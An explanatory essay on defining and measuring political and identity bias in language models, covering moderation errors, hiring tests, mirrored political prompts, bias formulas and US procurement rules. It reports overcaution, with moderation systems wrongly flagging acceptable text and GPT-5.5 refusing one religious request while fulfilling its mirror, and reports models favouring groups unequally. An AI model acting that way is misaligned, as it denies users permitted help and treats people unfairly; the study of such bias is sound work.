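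High scores can both help and harm the groups that receive them. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) studied how five moderation systems wrongly flagged acceptable text. All five handled text about non-Christian religions badly. In online comments and social media posts, text about women, LGBT people and non-Christians was generally wrongly flagged more often than text about men, straight people and Christians, though this pattern did not hold for race. A filter that reacts strongly to the word "gay" will catch insults to gay people, but it may also block someone who writes "I'm gay".

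The errors affected men as well as minorities. In a second collection, mostly summaries of films and television episodes, OpenAI's system wrongly flagged text about men at five times its overall error rate, and Claude wrongly flagged about a quarter of the acceptable text about men. These errors do not follow a simple ranking of groups by vulnerability.

Filters also don't reliably protect the people whom harm avoidance is meant to protect. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested the automated filter on the streaming site Twitch with misogynistic, racist, ableist and homophobic messages. On some datasets, up to 94% of the messages got through. When the researchers added slurs to the messages, the filter removed every message.

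People's own preferences give the vulnerability defence some support. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), which controlled for political affiliation, the predicted probability of asking for a given comment to be removed was 33% for women and 30% for men, and 39% for Asian participants and 35% for Black participants. But a preference for more moderation in general doesn't show that an insult to women does more harm than the same insult to men. The defence can in principle justify some differences between groups, though not the gap between the parties, and it would need evidence about harm to justify the size of the others.

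### Choosing between job candidates

Rozado (2026) later applied the same method to hiring in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*. He gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions and 30,690 valid decisions, the models chose the CV with the woman's name 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women.

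Accuracy cannot explain this gap, because each CV appeared under both a male and a female name. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced the labels between the sexes, the gap disappeared. The models favoured women more in professions that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48), which suggests that stereotypes about jobs contributed. But they favoured women at least slightly in all 70 professions, including carpentry, so stereotypes can't explain the whole preference.

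The order of the CVs mattered even more than gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, although position was unrelated to merit. When they rated CVs one at a time, the difference between men's and women's ratings was negligible. Gender may therefore have worked mainly as a tie-breaker between nearly equal candidates. Rozado used AI-written CVs with closely matched qualifications, so the gender preference might be smaller when one candidate is clearly better.

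It is also unclear whether this asymmetry is political. Training against sex discrimination might have overcorrected, which would fit the harm-avoidance explanation, but Rozado leaves the cause open. Other hiring tests have found bias against women instead. The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) describes a study that used Indian job advertisements and found that most models steered equally qualified women towards lower-paid work.

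### Mirrored political requests

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a more directly political test. The researchers, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, drew up 50 pairs of topics with similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked models to argue for and against each topic. In one example, GPT-5.5 declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a few qualified criticisms, but it answered the same request about Christianity with a long list of harms.

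An AI judge scored whether the tone and framing of paired answers matched, and separately rated how helpful each answer was. The researchers call the second score "helpfulness consistency", but it averages the ratings of individual answers, so a model that was equally unhelpful to both sides would score badly. They also ran an existing test of even-handedness, which checks whether a model gives comparable help with opposing requests.

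| Model | Matching tone | Helpfulness | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after retraining | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

Most of these models gave both sides comparable help but framed the answers differently. The scores measure the size of that difference but not its direction, so a model that favoured the right would also score badly. Grok 4.3 did worst of the commercial models on both tone and even-handedness, even though its maker, xAI, has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. GPT-5.5 also judged the answers, including its own, but the researchers report that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

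Accuracy could explain some of the differences in tone, since Obama and Reagan had different records and truthful criticism of them should differ too. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 declined one religious request and fulfilled the other, because critics can document harms in the history of both religions. Harm-avoidance explains that difference better, since Muslims are a minority in the United States and a sweeping attack could feed hostility towards them. Harm-avoidance less obviously explains the asymmetry that Phan and colleagues also report on gun control.

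The retraining took only about 1,000 prompts. It rewarded Qwen3-14B, a small open model, for balanced framing and useful answers, and it also moved the model's policy preferences towards the centre. Some of the inequalities it reduced had favoured white people. Before retraining, the model's choices in hypothetical trade-offs implied that the lives of every non-white group tested were worth less than those of white people. Retraining brought the values much closer together.

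This is better evidence than RightWingGPT that developers can reduce a lean without making a model useless, but it doesn't fully answer Hagendorff. The helpfulness score penalises refusals and heavy caveats, so a model can improve by attacking Islam as harshly as it attacks Christianity. He could object that such a model is fairer only because it is less harmless. A developer could also make the two answers match by adding the same caution to both, and a consistency test alone cannot show which level of caution is right.

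## How "bias" should be defined

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Donald Trump issued on 23 July, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). But an accurate answer sometimes favours one party, as with tax cuts, and the order doesn't explain how to measure truthfulness or neutrality, or what to do when they conflict.

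Rozado made that complaint when he proposed a project to measure the two separately. The project's Manifund page also names Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies why some people forecast events better than others. The project won $50,000 from the grant programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose *ACX Grants Results 2025* says Tetlock will assist.

### A formula for ideological bias

Rozado's proposal gives each model two scores. *Viewpoint preference* (VP) is how far a model favours certain views, people or institutions, whatever the facts. It covers much of what he measured in 2025. *Epistemic integrity* (EI) is how well a model handles evidence. To score well, a model must judge opposing claims by the same standards, reproduce each side's arguments without caricature, recall facts correctly and make forecasts with the right degree of confidence. He then combines the two scores:

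ideological bias = VP × (1 − EI)

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A model with a VP of 0.6 and an EI of 0.9 has an ideological bias of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. With an EI of 0.5, the same VP would give a bias of 0.30, five times as much. The idea is that a preference is not a bias if the model arrived at it by weighing the evidence properly.

The formula works for factual questions but not for normative ones. When EI is 1, it gives an ideological bias of zero, however strong the preference. A model could answer accurately about every study of deterrence and every wrongful conviction, argue for execution as well as any supporter, and still tell users that the death penalty is wrong. Its bias score would be zero, even though its answer breaks Rozado's own rule of neutrality on values.

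A model with a VP of zero also has zero bias, even if it ignores evidence. Rozado accepts this result because he regards bias and poor reasoning as separate concepts, and a model that endorses the left's myths as readily as the right's is not partisan. But a model can also reach a VP of zero by presenting both sides of every dispute as equally well supported. If it described the evidence on whether tax cuts pay for themselves as evenly balanced, it would mislead users without favouring either party. Rozado's plan to plot each model on both scores would make this problem visible, which the bias figure alone does not.

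The formula also gives odd results between the extremes. A strongly partisan model with a VP of 0.9 and an EI of 0.9 scores 0.09, slightly lower than the 0.10 for a nearly neutral model with a VP of 0.2 and an EI of 0.5. Because EI combines several skills, it can also fall for reasons unrelated to politics. A small model that often gets dates wrong would count as more biased than a large model with the same lean.

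One repair would be to use the formula only for factual questions and count any preference on normative questions entirely as bias. That would agree with what Rozado wrote in 2023, although someone would still have to split mixed questions, such as the minimum wage, into factual and normative parts.

### The turnabout tests of 2026

Rozado's later work depends less on the formula. In 2026 he reported on Manifund that he had submitted a paper, "Beyond Viewpoint Affinity", to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It treats political bias as inconsistency, meaning that a model changes its standards of evidence when only the political details change. A turnabout test checks for this by swapping the political side in otherwise identical material. This extends the method of his moderation and CV tests.

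The experiments covered thirty language models. In some experiments, the models judged work that had little to do with politics, such as mathematical proofs, computer code, paintings and CVs, while the politics of the person who produced it varied. The models favoured people on the left, but only modestly on average, and more capable models favoured them less.

Other experiments used material that was itself political. Models assessed research designs, news articles, protesters' behaviour and data on whether policies worked, while the experiments varied the source, the group involved or the side that the outcome favoured. The gap in favour of the left was larger in these experiments, and more capable models showed no comparable improvement.

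Rozado also tried to remove the gaps by telling models to take a centrist view, be rigorous about evidence or ignore irrelevant political cues, and by having them reason for longer. Each method narrowed the gaps, but none eliminated them. His update gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how often the larger gap would change a model's verdict.

The experiments on people's politics are easier to interpret than those on evidence about policies. Who wrote a proof doesn't affect whether it is valid, so neither accuracy nor values can justify marking a proof down because its author is conservative. But when a model judges evidence about a policy, it may already have good reason to expect one result.

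### Why a fair judge may treat mirrored claims differently

Two studies may have the same methods and sample size, but one finds that a policy worked and the other that it failed. If a large body of earlier research suggests that the policy works, a careful reader will find the favourable study easier to believe, and a turnabout test could record that as bias.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large the effect can be. It is simplest in odds:

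odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Evidence with a strength of 3 triples a claim's odds. A claim with a probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, which rise to 12 to 1, or a probability of 0.92. A claim with a probability of 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, which rise to 3 to 4, or a probability of 0.43. A reasoner who follows the rule can therefore give the evidence the same weight in both cases and still end up believing one claim and doubting the other.

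A fairer test would therefore compare the model's probability for each claim before and after it saw the evidence. If the odds tripled for both claims, the model was consistent. If they tripled for the claim that pleases the left but rose by only half for its mirror image, from a probability of 0.2 to 0.27, the model discounted the evidence for the second claim, and its earlier beliefs could not explain why.

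Rozado accepts in general that some asymmetries may reflect differences in the evidence, but his update reports no measure of the models' priors. The objection is strongest against the experiments with the larger gap, which concern policies and protests, because models can have strong priors about those subjects. It is weak against the experiments on proofs and code.

But earlier beliefs can be slanted too. If a model took its 0.8 from one-sided text, its conclusion would be slanted even if it made no mistakes in the calculation. Forecasts can help check for this. Of the claims that a model considers 80% likely, about 80% should turn out to be true, whichever side they favour. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test by having models predict economic findings, and most of the models erred towards government intervention.

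Psychologists have had the same dispute about bias in people. In 2019 Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments on partisan bias and concluded that American liberals and conservatives were about equally biased. Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied that the experiments had not shown irrational bias, because researchers need a standard of accuracy or consistency before they can call a judgement biased. Rozado plans to give some of his tests to human participants. The results would show whether models are more consistent than people, but not which prior beliefs either should have held.

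### Approval, perception and behaviour

Other researchers define bias by asking the people on each side of a dispute. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. On a controversial question, Stray would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view alongside others. Among the answers that both sides approve at equal rates, the best is the one with the highest rate. An answer approved by 60% of each side would beat one approved by 90% of one side and 40% of the other.

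Stray rejects two simpler standards. A model trained never to change anyone's mind would have to withhold good arguments, or even lie. A model trained only to state facts could still mislead people through its choice of which facts to mention.

Stray expects the answer that both sides approve of most equally to also be rigorous, provided that people on both sides care about accuracy. This is optimistic when a party has taken a position that contradicts the evidence. A correct answer about tax cuts may satisfy fewer Republicans than Democrats, and closing that gap might mean softening the answer. Stray would leave out positions that few people hold, and he notes that it would be tiresome for a model to keep hedging about whether the earth is round. But his approach would still include a belief held by tens of millions of people, however weak the evidence for it.

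Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant as users perceive it. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that they put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. One answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, supported abolishing the death penalty and mentioned neither victims' families nor possible deterrence. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, users saw less slant and trusted the answers more.

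Democrats noticed the slant too, so Republican suspicion of AI companies cannot fully explain the ratings. But users' perceptions can't establish whether an answer is correct. Hall acknowledges that users may see a correct answer as slanted and a neutral-sounding one as correct, and says neutrality is "not a panacea".

By March 2026 Hall was putting more weight on evidence. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, he writes that people cannot judge whether an answer is biased by checking whether it takes their side. He wants models to present the strongest version of each view on contested questions, and to be decisive when the evidence points overwhelmingly one way. Hall has an interest in this approach because he advises Forum AI, which trains AI judges on the assessments of a bipartisan team of experts. The approach also depends on those experts keeping their politics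 out of their judgements.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of behaviour that count as bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one
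- refusing a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. One of its models scored the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Among the older models, o3's worst score was 0.138 and GPT-4o's was 0.107. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than emotionally charged conservative ones did.

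The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Few of the questions people ask ChatGPT are politically slanted, so its responses on politics could still lean substantially.

OpenAI's list includes amplifying a user's political stance, which a left–right score can miss because a chatbot that agrees with every angry partisan may have no lean on average. However, OpenAI wrote the standard, supplied the grader and made the products being tested. Someone also has to decide which views are "legitimate", and partisans will disagree about that.

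These definitions lead to different verdicts on the same answers. The table applies them, along with the executive order, to one factual answer and one value judgement, both given without qualification.

| Definition | "Tax cuts rarely pay for themselves" | "The death penalty is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| VP × (1 − EI) | Not biased if the model handles evidence well | Not biased if the model handles evidence well |
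| Turnabout test | Not biased if the model would judge a mirrored claim by the same standards | No verdict, because evidence alone cannot settle the question |
| Maximum equal approval | Biased if one side feels less fairly represented | Biased, because the answer leaves out supporters' views |
| Slant as users perceive it | Biased if users see it as slanted | Biased if users see it as slanted |
| OpenAI's five axes | Not biased | Biased if the model presents it as its own opinion or omits the other side |
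| Executive order | Complies, because it is truthful | Violates neutrality if the developer intended it and the user neither prompted it nor could readily learn of it |

OpenAI's definition comes closest to the rule Rozado set out in 2023, that models should be accurate on facts and neutral on values. His own formula does not distinguish bias from accuracy.

### Whether full neutrality is possible

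*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be completely neutral. A moderate answer is itself a political position, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Even a commitment to neutrality affirms particular values, such as tolerance. Training data and human feedback can add further slants. Because models generate text partly by chance, a model that is neutral on average may still sometimes give a biased answer.

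"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and describes eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, offer related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label its own slant. Across a system, a developer can treat every user the same, match the model to each user's politics, or disclose the model's overall lean. The eighth way is for society to have many models with different leans.

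Each option has a drawback. Refusing treats both sides alike but frustrates the user, and presenting opposing views as equals can make a weak one look credible. Matching users' politics gives them what they want but makes the model less impartial.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political bias cannot be well defined because political neutrality is not well defined. That is a fair criticism of a single left–right score, whose midpoint depends on the country and the choice of questions. But a turnabout test does not need a midpoint, because it compares two judgements by the same model. If the model gives a proof a lower mark because of its author's politics, the difference between the marks shows bias, and we can see this without knowing what a perfectly neutral model would believe.

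Such a test needs cases that really are counterparts. These are easy to find with a proof, where only the author's politics changes, and harder to find with pairs such as Obama and Reagan, which Phan and colleagues used.

### What US agencies require

US agencies have had to write contracts without settling how bias should be defined. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told them to include both principles in new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The memo's version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias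 tests, such as those with paired political prompts. The memo doesn't specify how similar the paired answers must be.

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, bars developers from *intentionally* building partisan judgements into a model's answers. That wording doesn't cover an unintended lean that comes from training text, although the order also says that models "shall be neutral". Under its instructions for the guidance, vendors can meet the duty to be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which makes a slant visible without removing it.

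By October 2026 two agencies were using noticeably different language. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" from its standard clause, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Several commenters had objected to the term. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. The law firm Wiley says in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause takes effect on 19 October and that formal rulemaking will follow.

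The Pentagon kept both principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a memo of 20 October described compliance as mandatory and gave purchasing officials contract language they can adapt to the risk of each purchase. A company selling the same chatbot to both agencies could therefore have to promise neutrality to one and only reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity to the other.
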